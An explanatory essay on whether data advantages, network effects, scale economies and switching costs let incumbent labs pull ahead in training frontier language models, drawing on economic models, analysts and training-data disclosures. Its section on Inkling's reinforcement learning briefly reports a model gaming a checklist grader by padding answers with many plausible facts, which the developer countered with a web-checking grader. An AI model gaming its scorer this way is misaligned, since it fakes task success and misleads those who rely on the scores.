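# Do Network Effects or Data Advantages Let Large Incumbents Pull Ahead in Training Frontier Language Models?

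## Where a model's training data comes from, and what a network effect is

A frontier language model is a general-purpose program that reads and writes text, with capability at or near the highest available at the time. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These companies are incumbents, meaning that they already have many users, a lot of data, or both when a rival tries to catch up. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that position strengthens itself, and whether a newcomer with enough money could train an equally good model without the incumbents' data and users.

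Thinking Machines is a newcomer of roughly this kind. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, leads it, and it raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released any model or product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model it had trained from scratch. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available. On the text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7%, against 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 47.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much smaller on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Inkling scored 97.1% and both rivals scored 99.9%. A shortage of data, users, computing power or experience could explain such gaps, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these causes.

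### How data enters a model

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes a vast amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the parameters. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much about how people reason in writing. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

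The larger developers publish vaguer figures. The European Union's AI Act requires them to summarise their training content on a standard template, which has only three size bands for each kind of content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies the broad bands as a way to protect trade secrets. The entries below come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5. Common Crawl, which appears in both, is a public repository of web pages. Synthetic data is data that AI models generate.

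| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | None |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl and others | Common Crawl and others |
| The company's own web crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Private data | Material from partners and other third parties | Licensed and other third-party datasets |
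| Data from users | ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it or send feedback |
| Synthetic data | From earlier GPT models and specialised internal and outside models | From several kinds of model, some of them unreleased Anthropic ones |
| Other sources | Tasks and examples by professionals and vendors | Physical texts that the company acquired |

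These lists show which kinds of source each company used, but they are nearly useless for comparing amounts. The template asks for totals by type of content, so each figure combines pretraining data with later training data, and a company ticks the same box whether a source supplied most of its data or very little of it. The top band also no longer separates large efforts from small ones. The blogger Kieran Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model with 3 billion parameters is in the same text band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody audits the answers. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of these documents run by academic researchers, graded both summaries D+ for usefulness and found no summary for 46 other models that the researchers think need one.

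Post-training follows pretraining and turns a model that predicts text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. In part of this stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. Inkling's example answers were synthetic. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that they came from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

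Most of Inkling's post-training computation then went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks and their scoring rules are called reinforcement learning environments. People wrote some of Inkling's environments and software generated others, and Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million attempts. The model therefore produces most of the data at this stage, while the developer has to supply the tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts. Thinking Machines used an automated grader that compared each answer with a checklist, but found that a model could game it by including many plausible facts, some of which might match items on the list. It therefore added a second grader that checked every factual claim by searching the web. To teach forecasting, the company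 used many real-world questions with known outcomes.

People also contribute data at this stage. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office and other knowledge work, and Anthropic lists preference data, which are records of which of several answers a judge preferred. Since 25 September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also allowed it to train on users' conversations with Claude unless they opt out, whereas previously users had to opt in (Open Terms Archive, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). A new company starts with no such conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic don't state in their summaries how many conversations they train on or at what stage of training they use them.

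The last point at which data enters is when someone uses the model. The user's question goes into the model's context window, the material it can process at once, along with any attached files, web pages fetched by a search tool, or notes about the user saved by a memory feature. Inkling's context window holds up to 1 million tokens, about one 45-millionth of the amount used in its pretraining. This data can change the answer a great deal, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next user gets the same model.

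### Network effects, scale and switching costs

An incumbent has a data advantage if it performs better because of data its rivals cannot obtain at similar cost. It can have this advantage without having many users, for example by owning a unique archive. Arguments about users rest on other mechanisms, and economists developed most of the terms for them long before chatbots.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave the standard account of network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct when users benefit from being able to reach each other. Their example was the telephone, and a messaging app works the same way because it becomes more useful to a person with each friend who joins. The effect is indirect when more users lead to more complementary products. For example, a computer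 operating system with many users attracts more software, which makes it more valuable even to buyers who don't care about interacting with its other users.

A product's network includes the users of all products compatible with it. If two telephone companies connect their lines, a subscriber to either can call the customers of both, so the larger company no longer has the advantage of a larger network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks therefore tend to resist compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to want it.

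*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) describes a data feedback loop, also known as a data network effect or flywheel, as a cycle in which more users generate better data, better data improves the service, and the improved service becomes hard to displace. The users need no contact with each other. (Three of the four economists who wrote the paper have advised technology firms on AI competition cases; the fourth joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research.) Web search is the usual example. Each click is a hint about which result people wanted, and a search engine can use these hints to rank results better for the next person who types the same words. The loop depends on across-user learning, in which data about many people improves the service for everybody. If the data contains little useful information, or the improvement is too slight for anyone to notice,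 more users bring no further advantage.

A producer has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it makes more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip factory costs $10 billion to build and that each chip then costs $20 to make. The average cost per chip is $1,020 if the factory makes 10 million chips and $30 if it makes a billion. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, find the same cost structure in large AI models, where training is a large one-time cost and serving each further request costs little by comparison.

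A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend when moving from one provider to another. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace it to an investment that is specific to the current seller and that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. Someone changing banks, for example, has to move salary payments and standing orders and learn a new system. They review an estimate by the economist Oz Shy, who inferred from prices and market shares that changing banks in Finland cost customers between nothing and 11% of the average balance, depending on the bank. The cost of learning a system arises only once, so a customer who returns to the old bank doesn't have to learn its system again, but other costs recur with every move.

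Multi-homing means using several competing providers at once, such as two messaging apps on one phone. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) connect it with compatibility, because when services can exchange data, a newcomer can draw on the incumbent's network and users can try the new service without giving up the old one.

### The formal difference

Katz and Shapiro's model makes it possible to say exactly how these mechanisms differ. A buyer in it values a product at

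r + v(N)

where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if nobody else had it, N is the number of users the buyer expects it to have, and v(N) is the extra value that those users bring. (They write y for the size of the network.) With no other users v is zero. It rises as N rises, though each additional user adds less than the one before. The buyer subtracts the price and picks whichever product leaves the most. Two otherwise identical products can therefore both find customers only if the difference in their prices exactly matches the difference in v. If a large network is worth $5 a month to each member and a small one $3, the small firm must charge $2 less for a product that is in every other respect as good.

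A switching cost fits the same notation. Staying with the present supplier is worth r minus its price, and moving is worth r minus the rival's price minus s, where s is the cost of the move. Neither expression includes N. Instead, s depends on the accounts this customer has set up, the habits they have learned and the history they have stored. A customer of a bank with a million depositors can face the same s as a customer of a bank with a hundred. Farrell and Klemperer similarly say that switching costs arise when buyers want their own successive purchases to fit together, while network effects arise when buyers want to be compatible with other people.

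Economies of scale change neither r nor v. The firm's total cost is G + gx, where G is the fixed cost, g the cost of each unit and x the number of units, so the average cost, G/x + g, falls as output grows. Customers benefit only if the firm lowers its price or spends the saving on a better product. Katz and Shapiro set both G and g to zero, so cheaper production cannot be the reason when a single firm in their model takes the whole market. They call the remaining effect "demand-side economies of scale".

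A data feedback loop differs slightly from all of these. The product's own quality, r, depends on the data that earlier users left behind, so a user's benefit rises with the number of other users, as under a network effect, but with a delay and through what the producer learns. If every other user vanished overnight, a messaging app would immediately become worthless to the remaining user, while a search engine would, for a while, rank pages as well as it had the day before.

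### What each mechanism predicts

Under a network effect, buyers' expectations can determine how firms divide a market. Katz and Shapiro found that the same costs and tastes can lead to several different outcomes. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. When products are incompatible, their model always has an outcome in which all firms share the market equally. It has a single-firm outcome only if v(A), the benefit a buyer gets from a network of A users, is at least A, where A is also the most anyone would pay for the product with no other users (the model scales its units so that A can be both a price and a number of buyers). The benefit from other users therefore has to be large relative to what the product is worth by itself. Farrell and Klemperer write that competition in such markets is usually unstable at first, and firms charge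 low prices to win early adopters. The market then "tips" to one network, and entry becomes hard because a newcomer has to persuade many people to move at once, each of whom would rather wait for the others.

Switching costs lead markets to develop differently. Firms attract new customers with a low price and charge them more once they are settled, a pattern that Farrell and Klemperer call "bargain-then-ripoff". Where firms have to charge old and new customers the same price, the one with the most existing customers gains the most from keeping its price high, which leaves new customers for smaller rivals. This makes small-scale entry easier, and large firms tend to lose market share to small ones. Large-scale entry remains difficult if it requires winning over other firms' existing customers, though in a fast-growing market an entrant may reach a workable size on new customers alone.

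Large fixed costs limit how many firms a market can support, because each must sell enough to recover its outlay. Katz and Shapiro stress that network effects set no such limit, so an equilibrium with any number of firms remains possible. In the simplest models of price competition with scale economies, the firm with the lowest total cost wins the whole market. Vipra and Korinek accordingly expect the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier. Yet a challenger that can pay the fixed cost and find enough customers reaches the same average cost as the incumbent, and its first customers are no worse off for buying before others do.

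When an incumbent has a data feedback loop, an entrant starts with a worse product, even if its production costs are lower. The entrant can charge less while it gathers its own data, unless the incumbent's service is already free, as search engines are. Asoni and colleagues regard the combination of free services, feedback loops and network effects as especially hard on small rivals. How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how quickly additional data stops helping. Multi-homing, or using several providers at once, weakens most of these effects because customers can try a newcomer without leaving their current provider. However, Marro and Torr acknowledge that some economists dispute whether lower switching costs always increase competition.

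A company in Thinking Machines' position can pay a fixed cost with investors' money and offset each customer's switching cost with a discount. The same discount achieves little against a network effect unless each customer also believes that others will accept it. Any of these mechanisms could explain a high market share, so the choices of first-time users are more informative. These users have no supplier to switch from, so if they still favour the largest one when a rival offers an equally good product at the same price, switching costs cannot be the reason.

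## The case that no developer can keep a data advantage

Several analysts, investors and economists think that a newcomer with enough money can catch up with the incumbents, because neither data nor users give anyone a lead that lasts. They stress different points, but together their reasoning has five steps:

1. Most pretraining text comes from sources that many firms can reach, above all the public web.
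2. Each extra batch of data improves a model less than the batch before it.
3. What one firm learns soon reaches its rivals, through published papers, staff who change jobs, vendors who sell data to several developers, and the outputs of the models themselves.
4. A chatbot is no better for one person because a neighbour uses it too.
5. A large market share therefore does not reinforce itself, and a rival with enough money and skill can catch up.

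### Benedict Evans's version

The technology analyst Benedict Evans made this case in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026). He counted about half a dozen organisations with frontier models of nearly equal ability, which overtook one another every few weeks. A company could drop out of this group, as Meta had, or fail to join it, as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft had, and Chinese developers were about six months behind. But Evans knew of no mechanism that would give one company a lead the others could never match. Windows, Google Search, iOS and Instagram had such a mechanism, in which market share brought more market share and rivals could not break in however much they spent.

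OpenAI had a clear lead in users, with 800 to 900 million a week. Evans thought this lead was fragile because most people used ChatGPT so little. Only 5% of users paid, and OpenAI reported that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. Evans concluded that most people don't notice the differences between models or benefit much from features such as memory, which he considered a reason for users to stay rather than a network effect. He also doubted that such light use gives OpenAI much of a data advantage.

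The figures are weaker support for that doubt. If they apply to 800 million people, the other 20% are 160 million people who each sent at least 1,000 messages in a year, for a total of at least 160 billion. That is a lot of conversation, even if most users contribute little of it, but message counts don't measure how much a model would learn from it.

Evans expects companies to compete on brand and distribution when their products are hard to tell apart. Google and Meta were gaining chatbot users quickly because they could promote their assistants to people who already used their other products. Anthropic's models often topped benchmarks, yet few consumers had heard of them. So incumbents can have a large advantage in winning users without having one in training models.

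Evans allows two exceptions. One is continual learning, where a model would keep improving from experience after its release. The other is proprietary data, if having more of it turns out to matter. This could be user data, though Evans finds it unclear how much would count as a lot, and the older platform companies already have plenty. It could also be business data, such as records inside SAP and Salesforce software or the millions of spreadsheets inside investment banks. AI developers can sometimes buy such data or pay people to create it, but all their large rivals can do the same.

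That reply works for data that is for sale, but not for data that one company owns and keeps for itself. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that Google and Meta pretrain on material from their own platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, while data-rich companies restrict other developers' crawlers. Owning such an archive has not always kept Google ahead. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in July 2026, and Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) attributed its delays partly to poor staff morale. One late model shows that data is not enough for a lead, but it doesn't show that the data is worthless.

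In July, OpenAI's new models drew level with Anthropic's Fable after a couple of weeks, and Evans (2026) wrote that no company had a clear path to a lasting lead. Evans also pointed out in *Ways to think about token pricing* that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had returned to the leaderboards within six months. However, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has access to posts on X. Their return shows that rich companies with their own data can catch up, but it does not establish that no developer can keep a data advantage.

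### Earlier versions, and what has changed since

Before ChatGPT existed, Casado and Lauten (2019) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar case about startups that sell AI to businesses. In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, they argued that most "data network effects" are only effects of scale. Netflix, for example, can recommend films better when it has more viewers, but those viewers don't interact with each other. Casado and Lauten also thought that data lacks the usual economies of scale, because each new piece of useful data tends to cost more to find and clean, and helps fewer customers.

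Casado and Lauten's main example was a study by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs, who looked at questions customers asked a support chatbot. Some simple questions came up often, such as where a package was, but most were messier, and many came up only once. The share of questions covered by the collected examples levelled off at 40%, after which collecting more brought no advantage. They allowed for exceptions. A cancer test that is 85% accurate may attract far more use than one that is 80% accurate, and that use brings in more data. A company can also keep an advantage when its sources won't supply anyone else.

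Language models have since removed much of this limit. A pretrained model can recognise an oddly worded question about a late package even if no customer has used those words before, so a new support company needs far fewer examples of its own, and old support logs are less of a barrier to entry. This also shows that the point where extra data stops helping depends on the method, so a better method could make more data worth collecting again.

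The next well-known statement was a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, posted on an internal system in early April 2023, according to Love, Metz and Alba (2023), *‘We have no secret sauce’*. After the memo leaked, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it as Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that the firm disagreed with it. Sernau argued that developers of open models were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it by training a small set of extra parameters instead of the whole model. Researchers from several universities spent $300 to train Vicuna, a model built on LLaMA, on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Sernau added that Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, so Google could assume that its rivals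 knew everything it knew.

Sernau predicted that open models would eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its approach, and that people would not pay for restricted models when comparable ones were free. Neither has happened. Evans cited reports in July 2026 that developers were earning gross margins of 40–50% on running their models, before the cost of training new ones. He also wrote that Meta, which the memo called the one clear winner, had abandoned its Llama models.

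Sernau's claim that knowledge spreads has held up better. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that on some benchmarks the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8.04% at the start of 2024 and by 1.70% about a year later. Abbott argues that the gap would have stayed the same or grown if incumbents' data were decisive, and that developers can replace much of that data with open datasets, licences, synthetic data and distillation. The size of such a gap depends heavily on the test, though. Inkling nearly matched its rivals in competition mathematics but was far behind them on Humanity's Last Exam. Knowledge also spreads less through publication now. Korinek and Vipra write that most labs published their findings on model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and have since become more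 secretive.

The same two economists, Vipra and Korinek, had rejected the memo's main conclusion in 2023. They saw significant barriers to entry at the frontier, mainly from economies of scale. They thought network effects were real but "relatively minor" by comparison. These effects would arise because users' conversations could help train a model and people would write more tutorials and prompting advice for the most popular one. They also counted proprietary data as an advantage for the big technology companies.

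When the paper was first written, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By the 2024 revision, 16 labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. The original GPT-4 was no longer at the frontier by then, so the gaps between the newest models are better evidence. On a leaderboard where people compare two answers, the scores implied that OpenAI's top-ranked model would beat the fourth-ranked model only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI still had far more users than anyone else, but this had not given it a comparable lead in quality.

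### Who gains when one more person joins?

Each person who bought a Windows computer in the 1990s gave software developers one more possible customer. With enough buyers, developers wrote more programs, which benefited everyone who already owned a Windows computer. A rival could build a better operating system and still fail, because users were waiting for programs that developers wouldn't write until the system had more users.

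When a person joins Instagram, other users benefit directly because friends can see that person's photographs and share their own. A competitor could copy every feature of the app and still have little to offer a new member whose friends had stayed on Instagram.

In an online marketplace, a new buyer gives each seller another potential customer. This attracts more sellers, who give all buyers more choice. At first, the new buyer does little for other buyers and may even outbid them for a scarce item. A rival marketplace has to attract both groups at once, since neither has much reason to come without the other.

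When someone joins ChatGPT, existing users get the same answers as before. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models also gain little. Evans points out that people who use such a product don't know or care which model runs behind it, so a developer doesn't need to pick the model with the most chatbot users. If the new user pays, the money helps cover OpenAI's fixed costs. If computing capacity is short, as it was in the first half of 2026, there may be slightly less of it for everyone else. The value that other users add, v(N) in Katz and Shapiro's notation, is close to zero.

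Popularity can make a chatbot easier to copy, whereas Facebook's popularity makes a rival harder to launch because people's friends are already on Facebook. ChatGPT's friendly, helpful manner was distinctive at first, but From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* describes how every major lab soon reproduced it. ChatGPT's outputs showed rivals what to aim for and became part of the public training data once people had posted enough of them online.

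Later users may still benefit if OpenAI trains its next model on a new user's conversations. This data feedback loop would raise r, the quality of the product itself, while leaving v(N), the value of having other users on the network, near zero. So the lack of an immediate benefit to other users isn't enough to show that no developer can keep a data advantage. The returns to user data must also fall quickly.

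### Testing the premises

The claim about the neighbour follows from how current chatbots work. The other premises are empirical claims about how much useful text rivals can obtain, how fast the returns to data fall, and how quickly methods spread. Any of them could be true of web text but not of conversations or business records, or could stop being true within a few years.

Diminishing returns are not enough for a smaller firm to catch up. Suppose quality rises with the logarithm of a firm's data, so that every doubling brings the same improvement. In a hypothetical example, the leader has 100 units of data and gains 10 a year from its users, while a challenger has 10 units and gains 1. Both increase their data by 10%, so both improve equally and the gap stays the same. It closes only if returns fall faster than this or the challenger finds data elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra cite a similar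 result by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour lagging firms if returns decrease quickly enough. They also state that user data is not the main source of improvement in models, but do not measure its contribution.

Evans says developers use mostly the same science and training data and get mostly the same results. Models from different companies do make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and shared web data is one proposed cause. However, these errors would be correlated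 even if the models had no training data in common, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Developers can also start with the same web pages and end up with different training data, because each has to decide what to discard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of filters would have removed 80–88% of the text in each of its groups of web pages on science, code and mathematics, about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. Such choices can affect results considerably. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that a model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a carefully filtered version of Common Crawl, scored 6.6 points higher on a general knowledge test than the earlier MAP-Neo, with 40% less computation. The DCLM researchers released their code, so anyone could use this improvement.

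Greater computing power may eventually make skilful filtering less important. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters helped the smallest models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. From further experiments, the researchers estimate that training on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 calculations. That is about 250 times the estimated training computation of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, so choosing text well probably still helps.

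Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of computing power and skill. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation was

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training computation) + period + developer + remainder

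The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures how much better a company does than its computation would predict. Ten times more computation would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. At the frontier, computation explained 80–90% of performance. Across all models, the developer accounted for 14–18% of the differences in performance, and the most efficient developers needed about 61 times less computation than small ones for the same score. Sernau was therefore wrong that there is no secret sauce, but developer-specific advantages mattered most for building small, cheap models. The estimated advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

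These results fit the view that data does not decide who leads, but they can't establish it. Mertens and colleagues calculated computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a company that trained on more data appears in their analysis as one that used more computation. Their developer term includes the effects of both better datasets and better engineering. They also left out reasoning models and relied on outside estimates for some large closed models.

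If computation matters most, market share could still reinforce itself, because more paying users bring in more revenue to buy computing power for the next model. Evans argues that investors can provide that money instead, and in May 2025 he called access to capital the leading labs' only moat (Fortune, 2025). Korinek and Vipra describe another way a lead could reinforce itself, in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to develop the next one faster than its rivals can. That lab could pull ahead even with no users and the same web data as its rivals.

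## The case that usage data lets the largest developers pull ahead

The main reply to Evans is that usage data already gives developers a way to build a lasting lead. When a programmer asks an AI coding tool to fix a bug, the tool's developer can record the request, the changes the model made, whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the result. Only a developer with users can collect these records. If the records improve the next model, and the better model attracts more users, the developer with the most users will improve its models fastest, even when its rivals have the same web text and as much computing power.

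*The Salience of Data*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, similarly concludes that data is most likely to separate one developer from another, because Google and Meta can match anyone's computing power and researchers often change employers. It quotes James Betker, an OpenAI engineer who wrote in 2023 that models trained on the same dataset for long enough end up nearly the same, whatever their design. If Betker is right, a developer needs data that others lack to keep its models different, though that data would not necessarily make them better.

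### Morningstar's argument from coding tools

The investment research firm Morningstar published the fullest version of this case in October 2026, ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing, in articles by Malik Ahmed Khan, Tucker Hawthorne and Dhruv Kothari. They argue that the leading developers are building moats, meaning advantages that competitors cannot easily wear down, but that these are not yet fully formed. Kothari's *Do AI Labs Like Anthropic and OpenAI Have Economic Moats?* (2026) describes a six-step loop: more users, more usage data, better fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), a better product, higher retention and a stronger network.

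Coding is the main example. *Here's How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building Economic Moats* (Kothari, 2026) argues that better models led programmers to use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex more, which gave both companies data for improving their models at coding. It adds that usage data helped them decide what else to build, such as Anthropic's design tool and its plug-ins for financial and legal research. Morningstar expects the same to happen with other kinds of work. Choosing products this way takes less data than training does, because a developer that knows which tasks its customers keep attempting can build a tool for them without training on their conversations.

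Kothari acknowledges that this is not a classic direct network effect like Facebook's. Morningstar calls it an indirect network effect, but Katz and Shapiro used that term for the benefits of complementary products. "Data feedback loop" is more exact, because the developer is improving its own product.

Morningstar's main figure is Anthropic's net retention rate, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier. A rate of 100% means their total spending hasn't changed. Anthropic's was above 500%, whereas 120–140% is excellent for a software company. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, gives a later figure of about 900%.

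By these numbers, customers buy far more than they used to, but retention can rise without any data loop. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for its programmers to ask Claude questions, and a year later pays $9,000 because it now leaves whole tasks to AI agents. Its retention rate is 900%, even if Anthropic has never trained on the company's data. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Sacra notes that an agent may call the model many times during one task, so spending can grow without a matching rise in users. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A bill like that raises the retention rate but gives the customer a reason to look for something cheaper.

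The retention rate has another weakness as evidence for a data loop, because the customers who matter most to it are probably not the ones who supply most of the training data. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. Most of the large customers are presumably businesses on commercial terms, which bar Anthropic from training on their content. A better test would be whether Claude improved faster than its rivals at the tasks where it had the most users, and by more than Anthropic's spending on computing power would predict.

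Morningstar would reconsider its view if the most valuable post-training data ended up with vendors who sell to every developer, because the usage-data loop would then be weaker than it looks. Developers appear to rely heavily on outside vendors for reinforcement learning environments, partly because business contracts restrict training on customers' data. *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026) bases Morningstar's rating of Anthropic mainly on the company's research know-how and cost advantages, and treats the network effect only as an emerging source of further support.

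### The incentive to learn from business customers

Business customers hold records, such as software under development, contracts and investment analyses, that may be worth more than most consumer chats. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, published in the legal and security publication Lawfare, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue that AI developers have strong incentives to learn from this material despite their promises not to train on it. They reason that high valuations require high growth, which requires new data, better models and new markets.

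The feared loop starts when a developer learns from its customers' inputs and widens its model's lead over open-weight alternatives. Businesses then depend on that developer more, which lets it demand looser terms on the use of their data and learn still more. Eventually it knows enough about an industry to compete with its own customers. Software, law and finance companies are the most exposed, because what their employees type into a model is often close to what they sell.

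Dinneen and Vagle find gaps in the current contracts. OpenAI promises not to use customers' inputs and outputs to "develop or improve" its services without consent, and Anthropic promises not to train models on them. It is unclear whether either promise covers summaries derived from many conversations or patterns in how a customer's staff use the model. The promises also may not stop the developers from using customer data to write evaluation tests or adjust a model's standing instructions. Customers would struggle to detect a breach, since only the developer knows what went into training.

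A developer with enough market power could require customers to share their usage data in order to use its best model. US antitrust law would do little to stop this, because it forbids firms from shutting out rivals but lets them demand tough terms from customers. The closest example is Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude Fable 5 to organisations that insist on zero data retention. Anthropic says that it keeps the data for safety work and doesn't train on it, but the refusal shows that a developer can tighten its data terms when customers badly want its model.

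Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether developers are learning from business data now, and they list reasons it might not work. Much of what makes a firm good at its business is tacit and may never appear in a prompt. Customers can run open-weight models themselves, and a developer that broke its promises would damage its reputation.

Competition is the biggest obstacle. A developer must already have market power to demand the data that is supposed to provide it, so this loop could enlarge a lead but would struggle to create one while customers can switch to a comparable model. For example, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

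### When learning from users protects an incumbent

Two groups of economists have worked out when a data feedback loop would keep one firm ahead. Their assumptions can be compared with what is known about language models, although neither group was writing specifically about them.

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model firms that improve their products by learning from customers. For across-user learning, where data about all customers improves the product for each of them, the working version by Hagiu and Wright (2020) gives a product the value

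s + f(N)

where s is its worth without any user data, N is the number of past periods in which the firm served the market, and f(N) is the improvement it has learned from doing so. Two firms with equal production costs compete on price. All customers value the products alike, so the better offer takes the whole market in each period. A firm will sell below cost to win customers now if what it learns from them will bring enough profit later.

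Each firm's prospects from learning come down to one number,

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to the next period relative to the present one. L is a weighted average of what data would add to the product, now and later, if the firm served everyone from now on. The entrant wins if its product without data is better than the incumbent's by at least the incumbent's L minus its own.

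As an invented example, suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, and its data adds $10 to the value of its product. The entrant has no data, but would gain $2 of value in each of five periods if it had the customers. With δ at 0.9, the incumbent's L is $10 and the entrant's is $7.37. To win, the entrant therefore needs a product that is worth $2.63 more without data. It starts $10 behind, but can make up the rest with low early prices. If it learned faster than the incumbent, gaining $3 a period, its L would be $11.06 and it would win with an otherwise identical product. If δ were only 0.8, its L would be $8.07 even at that faster rate, and it would lose.

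Whichever firm wins the first period keeps winning, because each period of sales adds to what it has learned. Starting with more data is therefore an advantage, but how quickly each firm improves as it gains data, and how long it keeps improving, can outweigh it. A better method available to both firms can favour either one. If neither has enough data to improve yet, a method that needs less data to get started favours the firm with more. Once both are improving, the firm that is behind benefits more from a method that lets them reach the limit of that improvement sooner.

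A data loop should protect a free chatbot better than a paid coding tool, because a rival to the paid tool can charge less while it learns. When both products are free, customers compare only their current quality, so the entrant in the example would need a product worth the full $10 more. Morningstar's best example comes from paid coding tools, the less protected market, and Sacra reports that OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively to win developers.

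In this basic version, customers don't have to guess what others will buy, because each of them can switch next period at no cost. They do have to guess if the product improves while people are using it, as some online services do. Everyone then wants the service that others are about to choose, so an incumbent that people expect to win can win even with a worse offer. This effect applies only weakly to current language models, because their parameters stay the same between releases. In *Data-enabled learning*, a shorter article on policy, Hagiu and Wright conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

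### When a market tips to one firm

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more alarming result. In their model, user data makes it cheaper for a firm to improve its product. Two firms take turns to invest, and raising quality by an amount x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α how much user data matters. The second term is the data advantage. For the same improvement, a firm with 80% of users pays 0.2αx there, while its rival with 20% pays 0.8αx. The larger firm improves more, gains users and has a still lower cost next time.

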